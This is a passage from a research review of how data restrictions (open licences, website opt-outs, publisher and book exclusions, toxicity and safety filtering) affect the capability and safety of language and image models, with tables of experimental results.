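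They trained models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on budgets of 50 billion and 300 billion tokens. Within each size and budget, only the data changed. These are the average scores of the largest models on 11 tests, after 300 billion tokens:

| Collection | Average score |
|---|---|
| DCLM | 59% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 57% |
| MixtureVitae | 56% |
| Comma | 50% |
| Common Corpus | 47% |

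DCLM and FineWeb-Edu are both heavily filtered web collections. The journal version, *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, 2026), describes the new collection as matching FineWeb-Edu and approaching DCLM, which is a fair summary of the results.

The same table includes a second measurement of the Common Pile, made by a different team, and the result is less favourable. Comma is 7 points behind FineWeb-Edu and 9 behind DCLM, compared with 3.2 behind FineWeb in the original experiment. Here the web collections are more selective, the tests are partly different, and the models trained on more than ten times as many tokens, so their scores depend less on guessing. The experiments don't show how much each difference contributed to the larger gap. Still, developers who train only on strictly licensed, human-written text should expect to lose closer to 7 or 9 points than 3, at least with small models.

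MixtureVitae's biggest advantage is in maths and programming. GSM8K consists of school maths word problems, and HumanEval and MBPP ask for short computer programs:

| Collection | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 53% | 32% | 38% |
| Comma | 6% | 13% | 22% |
| Common Corpus | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| DCLM | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Nemotron-CC-HQ is a filtered web collection from Nvidia. Comma does much better at programming than either web collection, because programmers release a lot of code under open licences. A developer who ignored licences could add that code to a web collection, so Comma's lead on these two tests is weak evidence about the effect of a licence rule.

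### Has the gap closed?

The same problem affects the claim for MixtureVitae as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues trained versions of their model on 100 billion tokens, leaving out parts of the data. The model scored 47% on GSM8K with all the data, 41% without the web text, and 3% without the instruction and reasoning data, about the same as models trained on ordinary web pages. So the gain in maths comes almost entirely from instruction and reasoning data, which the rival collections mostly lack and any developer could add to them. To isolate the effect of licences, someone would have to train a model on DCLM with the same instruction data mixed in, and that model might well pull ahead again.

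The closest thing to such a test is a comparison with SmolLM2-Instruct, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on both unlicensed web text and instruction data. MixtureVitae's model beats its scores of 37% on GSM8K, 28% on HumanEval and 37% on MBPP, though by a wide margin only on GSM8K, which tests maths. MixtureVitae's model was trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with about 11 trillion for SmolLM2. This is good evidence that openly licensed sources plus synthetic exercises can produce a capable small model. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the comparison covers only subjects in which MixtureVitae has an unusually large amount of practice material.

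That practice material also looks a lot like the tests, so test questions could have leaked into the training data and inflated the scores. To check, the team ignored very common words, looked for test questions that shared a run of 13 words with the training text, and rescored the models without those questions. This removed 84 of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K and 169 of the 500 in MBPP. The GSM8K score went from 53% to 54%, and the MBPP score stayed at 38%. The team also retrained the model without some of the sources that overlapped most with the tests, and performance did not change.

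These checks make it unlikely that the model memorised the answers, but they would miss reworded questions and questions with the same structure but different numbers. The team generated some of the maths problems from templates, and they acknowledge that a model trained on these might cope with new numbers but fail when a problem involves three students instead of two. Learning to solve a practised type of question is a real ability, but a narrower one than a general average suggests. This objection applies less to the language tests, where MixtureVitae is still 3 points behind DCLM.

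A further question is whether all of the text is openly licensed. Nguyen and colleagues sort the collection into three tiers by legal risk:

| Tier | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit open licences and public domain | 315.8 billion | 75% |
| Curated permissive sources whose origins are partly unclear | 88.6 billion | 21% |
| Government and civic websites | 16.8 billion | 4% |

The government tier includes pages from foreign and local governments, which, unlike US federal works, may be under copyright. The team relies on US fair use and the European Union's exception for text and data mining. They argue that governments publish these pages for the public to use, that the pages are mostly announcements, and that training on them doesn't compete with anything the governments sell. They also removed pages with notices such as "All Rights Reserved". The argument may be right, but it is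 a legal defence rather than permission, and developers who train on the whole web make a similar one. The team describes the collection as "risk-mitigated, not risk-free", and users can use the labels to leave out the tiers they consider too risky.

The synthetic text matters much more than the government pages, which are unlikely to explain the scores because they make up so little of the collection and have little to do with maths or programming.

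### Synthetic text from models trained on unlicensed data

Text written by a language model, such as a maths problem, has a disputed licence status if the model was trained on copyrighted books and websites, even if the text resembles none of them. Kandpal and colleagues excluded such text from the Common Pile because they consider it unsettled whether developers may choose any licence for the output of a model trained on unlicensed data.

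By contrast, slides published by inno3 (2026) argue that text generated by a well-designed system has no author and would be in the public domain by default, because copyright protects original human expression. The slides also note that synthetic text can indefinitely expand open collections, which are often well documented but too small.

*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch project that takes a middle position. The project allows a model to translate or rephrase material it already has the right to use, but not to write new text, such as a new textbook, from the model's own knowledge. For example, the project used a script to turn facts from Wikidata, a public-domain database, into stiff Dutch sentences, then had Microsoft's Phi-4 model make them more readable.

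If inno3's slides are right that synthetic text is free for anyone to use, a developer could train on it with little legal risk and get a better model. But synthetic text can pass on skills as well as facts from unlicensed sources, so the model's score would measure how well a developer can do when others have already trained on the web, not how well the field could do if nobody had.

MixtureVitae supports the claim that, on general tests, a small model trained with synthetic data from existing models can come within 1 to 3 points of models trained on strong web collections. It does not show that the gap has closed, or whether synthetic data from a model trained only on open text would work as well. That probably depends on how good the openly trained model is at maths and reasoning, and Comma's 6% on GSM8K suggests that a small one would be a poor source of such data.

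### Languages with less open text

Most of this evidence is about English, which has far more open text than other languages. *German Commons* (2025) collects about 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German from 41 sources, roughly a third of what the cleaned Common Pile contains in English and code. Open Dutch text is even scarcer. Common Corpus contains only about 8 billion Dutch tokens, mostly from texts around 140 years old.

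van Oort and colleagues raised the Dutch total to 36 billion tokens by working with archives, courts and government bodies. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that would be enough for a model with about 1.8 billion parameters. The text is also much narrower than the English collections. Documents from municipal councils make up nearly 40% of it, and another fifth is synthetic, mostly machine translations of YouTube transcripts. To make up for the shortage, the project added English, German, Danish and computer code, since related languages and code can improve a model's Dutch or its reasoning.

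Excluding a source because of its licence does more harm in a small language, where the source is harder to replace. The Dutch team excluded Dutch Wikipedia because it is licensed under CC BY-SA. If a court decided that a language model is an adaptation of its training data, the developer would have to release the model on the same terms. Kandpal and colleagues accept CC BY-SA, but they reject OpenAlex and YouTube Commons as unreliable, while the Dutch team uses material from both. Careful teams can therefore disagree about what "openly licensed" allows.

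Very little of the Dutch web qualifies. The team searched seven Common Crawl snapshots and found about 2.8 billion Dutch tokens on pages with a Creative Commons licence. They then removed pages whose licences had conditions they could not accept, kept only those with the licence in the header or footer, and checked the largest sites by hand. That left 37 million words, less than 2% of the original text.

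The developers did not train matched models on this corpus and on ordinary Dutch web text, so there is no direct measurement of how much the restriction reduces capability in Dutch. They say the public corpus contains little recent information about the world. They addressed this mainly by obtaining more text by agreement. The national consortium of news publishers and other partners provided about 25 billion Dutch tokens, which increased the Dutch total by about 70%, but the project cannot share that text with other developers. They also plan to use the model mainly to interpret documents that a user or database supplies, which makes gaps in its own knowledge less serious.

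## Controlled tests of honouring opt-outs and leaving out publishers and books

Honouring opt-outs removes far less text than restricting training to openly licensed text, so it should reduce capability less. In the main controlled test, Fan and colleagues found almost no loss on general benchmarks but some loss in medicine. Experiments with books and newspapers have found larger effects, mostly on fluency in a small language and on recall of particular books.

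### How an opt-out works

A robots.txt file contains groups of rules, each of which names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it may or may not visit. A group marked with an asterisk covers every crawler that the file doesn't name. Two lines are enough to ask GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay away from a whole site.

The robots.txt convention dates from 1994, long before anyone crawled the web to train language models, and it suits that purpose badly. Site owners can block every crawler, which also removes their sites from search engines, or list the AI crawlers one by one and keep the list up to date. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* that the large AI companies now use a different crawler name for each purpose. OpenAI has GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User for pages that a user asks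 to read. An owner can therefore refuse training and still appear in AI search results.

Compliance is voluntary, and the rules "are not a form of access authorization", according to the official standard. However, in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the rules.

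Fan and colleagues applied opt-outs retroactively, deleting pages that Common Crawl had copied before their owners objected. This is much stricter than obeying robots.txt only when crawling. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample of FineWeb-Edu pages from the million most visited websites, more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that had blocked Common Crawl from those same pages by August 2025. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found a similar pattern in a collection of captioned images built from Common Crawl, where 353,000 of the source sites' robots.txt files name Common Crawl's crawler. The researchers suspect that the owners added the rule after the crawler's visit.

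### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues define the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between two models that differ only in whether their training data respects opt-outs. To measure it, they trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. One model used the full FineWeb-Edu collection, and another used the version without opted-out sites, which has 8% fewer tokens. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers to simulate the whole news industry opting out. This cut the collection by roughly another 4%.

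| Test | Full collection | Opted-out sites removed | All listed news sites also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| MMLU | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| SIQA | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
| PIQA | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| HellaSwag | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| LAMBADA | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
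| WinoGrande | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Published average | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

In LAMBADA the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in WinoGrande it works out which of two things a pronoun refers to. (The ten scores in the last column actually average slightly more than the published 42.6, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.)

On these figures, models lose no capability when developers honour opt-outs or remove news sites. Removing news sites made no difference even on two sets of questions where newspapers should help, one about facts that change over time and one about political claims. Fan and colleagues think smaller publishers and republished articles supplied the missing information, which fits the evidence that most facts appear in many places.

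However, the average is weaker evidence than it looks. The filtered model's lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, where it scored 5.3 points higher. Removing websites is unlikely to make a model better at working out what a pronoun refers to, and guessing would score 50%, so most of that difference is probably due to chance. Without WinoGrande, the filtered model is slightly behind, at 41.1 to 41.4. All three models also score close to chance on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and only 7 points above chance on MMLU. Each column describes a single training run, so the experiment could easily miss a real one-point loss.

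The experiment would have detected a large loss. Nguyen and colleagues found that training on strictly open text lowered small models' scores by 7 to 9 points, and no loss of that size appears here. Kandpal and colleagues' open collection did worst on HellaSwag, apparently because it had so little everyday writing, whereas the opt-out filter left the HellaSwag score unchanged. Few hobbyists block crawlers, and the share of personal blogs in the collection rose slightly after filtering.

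The experiment also has limits that better benchmarks would not fix. The filtered collection still held trillions of tokens, far more than the 100 billion used, so the filter never made text scarce. The filter reflects opt-outs as of January 2025, and it left many republished copies of the removed articles in place. A developer who follows robots.txt site by site would keep those copies too, so the test gives a fair estimate of what such a developer loses. It does not measure what models would lose if the publishers' work were removed from the data entirely.

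### Losses on particular kinds of facts

Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a set of factual questions sorted by type. The filtered model did noticeably worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false claims written to mislead language models. The team suggests that scientific and medical sites contain a lot of structured information and that newspapers help a model recognise false claims, but they did not test either explanation directly. In a later experiment with much longer training, the differences on Pinocchio were generally smaller.

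For individual subjects, they used a cheaper method. They took a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and gave it a cooldown of another 100 billion tokens. In some versions, they put back pages from large opted-out sites in one field:

| Pages put back | PubMedQA | Pinocchio health and science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| News | 61.2 | 44.7 |
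| Maths and science | 61.6 | 45.6 |
| Medical | 63.0 | 46.9 |

Adding medical pages from sites such as WebMD, Healthline and BioMed Central raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, by 1.6 points. The other additions changed the score by no more than 0.2 points, so the gain is probably real, though it comes from a single run. It is also surprisingly large, because the team kept the added pages at their natural share of the collection, which for medicine works out at roughly 0.2% of the tokens.

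In a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion tokens in total, adding the medical pages didn't improve the PubMedQA score (57.0 with them, 57.4 without). These models may have been too undertrained to benefit from specialist text. The lack of any gain from news or maths is only weak evidence that those sites don't matter, because the team put back far less of that text. The medical sites supply about 10 billion tokens of the original collection, compared with 1 billion from the news sites and 1.4 billion from maths and science.

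Filtering also slightly reduced how much the models memorised. The team gave each model the first 256 tokens of 12,800 *New York Times* articles and compared its continuation with the original. The longest exact match averaged 23.1 before filtering and 21.3 after. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in the articles, accuracy fell from 28.9% to 27.5%. Fan and colleagues conclude that compliance reduces both copying and knowledge of the news. That is plausible, but guessing would score 25%, and a difference of 1.4 points on 1,000 questions could easily be chance. When the team added news pages back to the longer training run, accuracy on these questions stayed at about 30%.

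A model this small may not be able to store much detail from newspapers, whatever text it trains on. On the same questions, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family scored 36%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 90%.

### Newspapers and books in Norwegian

Norwegian researchers have measured the value of publishers' text more directly. In late 2023, publishers and authors' organisations asked the government for compensation if AI developers used their work, and the culture ministry asked the National Library to find out how much the work contributes to AI models. The library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. With the rights holders' consent, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on this material for *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024).

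The base collection has 40 billion words of web pages, Wikipedia, government reports, computer code, and books and newspapers that were free to use. The extended collection has 82 billion words and includes the books and newspapers that publishers control. The researchers trained a model from scratch on each collection for the same number of steps. They then trained the base model for 10,000 more steps on different parts of the publishers' text, and tested all the models on 28 Norwegian tasks grouped into nine skills.

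| Training text | Average score across nine skills | Change from base |
|---|---|---|
| Base collection | 46.0 | |
| Extended collection | 49.1 | +6.7% |
| Base, then newspapers | 48.9 | +6.4% |
| Base, then non-fiction books | 47.5 | +3.2% |
| Base, then translated books | 45.5 | −1.1% |
| Base, then fiction | 45.4 | −1.4% |

The percentages are relative, so the gain of 6.7% is about 3 points on the average skill score. Some of that gain may not come from publishers' text, because about 15 billion of the 42 billion extra words in the extended collection are foreign-language text and code from other sources, which the team added to keep the proportions steady. The models in the lower rows also had about 16% more training than the base model, and the base model was not trained further on its own text for comparison. Those rows are therefore better for comparing kinds of text with each other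 than for measuring the gain over the base model.

Newspapers helped most, but mainly with language. The score for Norwegian grammar, punctuation and idioms rose from 38 to 58, and translation rose from 42 to 53, while world knowledge rose only from 41.1 to 41.6. Fan and colleagues likewise found that removing news sites had little effect on factual knowledge. The Norwegian results also suggest that the language gain would be much smaller in English, where a model can learn good grammar from plenty of other edited text.

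Fiction and non-fiction differ by about 2 points on the average skill in this experiment, but that isn't enough to show that novels are useless for training. The fiction collection is less than half the size of the non-fiction collection, so the model repeated it more than twice as often in the same number of steps. The tests also favour factual and practical skills. Fiction produced the best score for varied and readable writing (64, compared with 60 for the base model), but no task involved writing a story or following a plot. The researchers say that measuring the value of fiction would require new benchmarks.

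The advantage of publishers' text almost vanished when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing open-weight model trained mainly on English. The model scored 53.4 with the base collection and 53.7 with the extended collection. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that either Mistral had already been trained on so much text that more of any kind added little, or its undisclosed training data already included similar copyrighted material. If the second explanation is right, the small difference is weak evidence of how much capability a developer would lose by having to follow the restriction from the start.

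Fine-tuning on about 5,000 Norwegian instructions also narrowed the gap between the two models trained from scratch, from 6.7% to 2.9%. Developers can therefore recover part of the lost performance after pretraining, at least on these tasks.

### Access to pirated books

In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) looked for a natural experiment because outside researchers can't retrain a commercial model without books. They selected up to 100 short passages from each of 12,916 books, about half of which were in the pirated Books3 collection. They hid one name in each passage and asked six models to supply it.

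Books in Books3 may also be more popular and more widely discussed online, so simply comparing them with other books would be misleading. Books3 contains far more books from the early 2010s than from other periods, apparently because the pirate library behind it was most active then. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used the share of Books3 published in each year to predict whether a book was in the collection, and then estimated how much the predicted inclusion raised accuracy.

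| Model | Average accuracy | Estimated gain from Books3, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 (indistinguishable from zero) |

In relative terms, the increases are 21–23% for the two OpenAI models and 7–9% for the next three. The gain was larger for obscure books, which have fewer online reviews and summaries to substitute for the text. For the most popular books the estimate was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling.

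The method works only if the publication year affects accuracy through Books3 alone. That is questionable, because readers have had less time to quote and discuss a book from 2022 than one from 2013. The results hardly changed when Jia and Nagaraj adjusted for the number of reviews and ratings on the site Goodreads, but those counts may not capture everything written about a book. Jia and Nagaraj also had no direct evidence of what most of the models had trained on.

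In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Matthew Sag raises a more serious objection to the test. He points out that earlier researchers had used the same task to detect memorisation, and argues that supplying a missing name is almost no evidence of whether a model can summarise, translate or reason. Jia and Nagaraj acknowledge that the test is narrow, but they describe the result as an effect on "performance". Sag's criticism is persuasive. The study is good evidence that larger models retain details from individual books, but it doesn't estimate how much general ability a model would lose without those books. It also doesn't report separate effects for fiction and non-fiction, so the Norwegian experiment remains the better evidence on that question.

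### How fast opt-outs are spreading

Opt-outs were rare until OpenAI announced GPTBot in the summer of 2023. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) tracked them at the websites behind three widely used training collections. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens from sites that fully blocked at least one major AI or archiving crawler rose from about 1% to 5–7%. Among the largest sources it rose from under 3% to 20–33%, and for news sites in that group from 3% to nearly 45%. The team forecast that another 2–4% of all tokens would become restricted by April 2025, which is in line with the 8% that Fan and colleagues removed in January 2025.

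The share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025 (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025, *Is Misinformation More Open?*). By January 2026, 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites did so (Tobitt, 2026, *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*). According to Search Engine Journal, 75% of the sites in that survey block Common Crawl, 62% block GPTBot and 46% use Google's training opt-out. Blocking Common Crawl has especially wide effects because many developers build their collections from its archive.

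Other kinds of site opt out much less often:

| Sites | Date | Share that opt out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand most visited | September 2025 | 25.2% block GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Million most visited | September 2025 | 10.6% block GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Shopping sites among that million | September 2025 | 4.0% block GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Misinformation sites | 2025 | 9.1% block at least one AI crawler | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
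| Software and finance start-ups | October 2026 | 3.2% block at least one training crawler | Mehri and colleagues |

Newspapers sell their text, so they have more reason to opt out than start-ups, whose websites are mostly marketing that they want AI systems to read. As opt-outs spread, the remaining web text therefore contains a larger share of advertising and unreliable news.

Robots.txt files also understate how many owners object. Longpre and colleagues found that 45–55% of tokens came from sites whose terms of service restrict crawling or AI use in some way. Most crawlers can't interpret these terms. A developer who honoured both the terms and robots.txt would lose far more text than Fan and colleagues removed.

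### Why the gap may grow

Fan and colleagues' simulation suggests that models would score about as well on general benchmarks even without any of the listed news sites in their training data. They did not run a similar test for medicine, where they had already found a gap. That gap should widen if the remaining health sites and the sites that republish their articles also opt out.

Larger models probably lose more capability from these exclusions. Jia and Nagaraj found an effect of Books3 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but none in the 8-billion version, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have been too small to learn much specialist knowledge. Larger training runs are also more likely to be limited by the supply of data, which would add to the loss.

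Opt-outs could also make models' knowledge out of date. A developer who obeys robots.txt only when crawling keeps the articles collected before a publisher opted out but gets no new ones, so the loss would appear first in questions about recent events. A benchmark built on older facts would not show it.

So far, though, average quality has held up. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored samples of FineWeb with the classifier used to select educational pages, and the share of tokens that passed rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Over roughly the same period, the share of tokens from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Such news makes up so little of FineWeb that its decline hardly affects the average.

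The gap may also grow more for some developers than for others. Newspapers including the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* block most AI crawlers but admit OpenAI's as part of licensing deals. A developer that can pay for such deals can honour every opt-out and still train on the articles, while a university or a small company has to do without them.

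## Controlled tests of removing content that teaches bad behaviour

Developers remove insults, threats and pornography from training data because a model may imitate them. They could instead keep this material and train the model afterwards not to imitate it, which is not an option for text they lack permission to use. Filtering is therefore worth a loss of capability only if it works better than later training. In experiments so far, filtering has reduced capability only slightly, but it has improved safety less than one might expect, and in one case it made the finished model easier to misuse.

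### How toxicity filters work and what they remove by mistake

The simplest filter is a word list. C4, a cleaned copy of Common Crawl from 2019, leaves out every page that contained any entry on a public list of obscene words. This kind of filter removes abuse, but also any novel or sex-education page that contains a listed word.

The alternative is a classifier, such as Jigsaw's widely used Perspective API, which was trained on forum comments that people had marked as obscene, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group. It scores text from 0 to 1, and Jigsaw suggests a threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. A lower threshold catches more abuse but removes more harmless text.

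These mistakes affect some dialects much more than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that C4's word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A program estimated each document's dialect from its word choice, so the figures don't show the identity of the writers.

Models also get worse at handling the language of these groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested several ways of making a model less toxic and found that they made it worse at predicting harmless text in African American English and posts containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) raised the same concern. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), it also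 found that using a toxicity classifier to control a model's output reduced toxicity more than filtering the training data did.

Newer filters use language models as classifiers, but these make mistakes too. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested a small Llama model from Meta as a candidate for their filter. It rated an article about sunglasses with a motorised shade 4 on a danger scale of 0 to 5, citing "self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The team chose other classifiers, combining two and using the higher score. They accepted more false alarms in order to miss less harmful text.

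### The trade-off in filtering toxic text

The most detailed measurements of what toxicity filters cost are from 2023. Longpre and colleagues, whose first author later led the audit of website opt-outs, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 filtered at different Perspective thresholds. They measured how often each model produced toxic text, partly with *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a set of sentence openings for a model to complete. They also fine-tuned the models to recognise hate speech and to answer questions from 30 datasets. The changes below are relative to the model trained on all the text:

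| Text removed | Share of text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic text) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

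A moderate filter cuts toxic output by about a quarter and worsens results on the other measures by 1% to 2%. C4's original word list had similar effects to the 0.7 threshold but removed 21% of the text instead of 14%.

The small differences are uncertain because each model was trained only once. The paper gives two sets of scores for the unfiltered collection, and they differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test. The steady decline from one threshold to the next is better evidence than any single row.

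Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models may answer questions less well because they had less text, but the kind of text probably matters too, since a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 slightly improved question answering. Documents with high toxicity scores tended to be longer and of higher quality than others. In the Pile, the older 22-source mixture, books were both unusually profane and unusually well written. Filtering may also reduce capability more once developers run short of text, since Mohri and colleagues found that large models can learn even from poor web pages, though they didn't test toxic ones.

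Losing the ability to recognise toxicity is a problem for companies that use models to moderate forums. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend prioritising recognition during pretraining and reducing toxic output afterwards.

### Adding toxic text to make correction easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took this idea further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by deliberately adding toxic text. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% and kept the amount of C4 text the same.

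They expected the extra text to help because of how models represent concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

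Here $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 that points in the concept's direction. The value is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity overlaps with, say, politics, suppressing toxicity will also damage the model's writing about politics.

In a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns in 4 dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and the difference shrank as the team added examples. In the full-sized experiment, the team trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from different parts of the model. The classifiers were only about 1 percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on 25% 4chan text, but a few parts of that model became especially good at separating toxic from harmless text, and those are the best places to intervene.

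The team then applied several corrections to a model trained only on C4 and to one whose training data included 10% 4chan text. Steering shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction while it writes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and ToxiGen is a set of prompts about minority groups.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean / 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean / 4chan | Loss in nats, clean / 4chan |
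|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

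The 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the clean model without correction, but less toxic after any of the corrections. The DPO result is the most relevant to ordinary development because developers commonly use methods of this kind. With DPO, the 4chan text made the corrected model much less toxic while raising the loss by only 0.02 nats.

The advantage is less clear with stronger steering, which damages the 4chan model more. At medium strength, the 4chan model's loss (2.85) is close to that of the strongly steered clean model (2.88). The 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Steered models became more toxic again when the 4chan share rose above 10%.

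The 4chan models trained on more text in total, and the team did not control for this by training a model with the same amount of extra harmless text. Also, Perspective measures offensive language, not willingness to help with a crime. Among the strongly steered models, prompts designed to extract harmful answers succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. With only 200 prompts, that difference could be due to chance.

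### Rewriting harmful text

Maini and colleagues tried to keep the information in harmful web pages while removing the harm. They scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite those scoring 1 to 3 with added context. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into moral lessons.

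They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this text and gave them all the same kind of safety training afterwards. At that point, nearly all attempts to get harmful answers failed, whatever the pretraining data. The differences appeared when the team fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, as a customer might, and tested them again:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeed after maths fine-tuning | Average on nine capability tests |
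|---|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Pages scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Filtering barely reduced general ability, but the filtered model was easier to misuse than the unfiltered one. Maini and colleagues think the filtered model never learned what harmful requests look like, and so did not learn how to respond to them. In another version, they inserted a warning marker into harmful pages and had the model avoid continuations likely to produce that marker, which reduced the attack success rate to 8.4%.

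The 5-point rise from filtering comes from a comparison of single training runs, so it needs confirmation. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides some, but it is not independent, because the two teams overlap and used much of the same data. Before any post-training, a model trained only on safe text was less safe than models also trained on rewritten text and refusals. The safest models were trained on safe text alone for the first 20% to 60% of pretraining, with the other material introduced after that. Average capability varied by only 1.6 points across the schedules.

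Both Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues found that a model with no exposure to harmful material is harder to make safe. They differ on whether the model should see that material in its original form, since Li and colleagues add toxic text while Maini and colleagues rewrite it. Their results may not conflict, because Li and colleagues measured offensive language immediately after correction, while Maini and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests after a correction had partly worn off. Neither team tested the other's method. Maini and colleagues' results favour rewriting, at least for models that customers will fine-tune, because the model trained on unfiltered text lost much more of its safety training.

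### Filtering unsafe images

Image models allow a cleaner test of filtering because researchers can precisely vary the share of unsafe images. Stable Diffusion 2.0, a 2022 model, changed other things besides filtering out sexual images, so the filter may not have caused the distorted bodies that many users blamed on it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 8 million images, changing only the share that a classifier judged unsafe. They gave each version 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts designed to produce violence, nudity and other unsafe content.

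| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of output | Distance from real photographs (FID, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 28.1 |
| 1.2% (the original collection) | 20.6% | 27.9 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.0 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 27.7 |

Filtering did not systematically reduce image quality on this measure, or on two others that compare images with their captions and with human preferences. This is good evidence against a large general loss. But the filter removed only 1.2% of the original collection, and these averages could miss a loss in one area, such as medical illustration.

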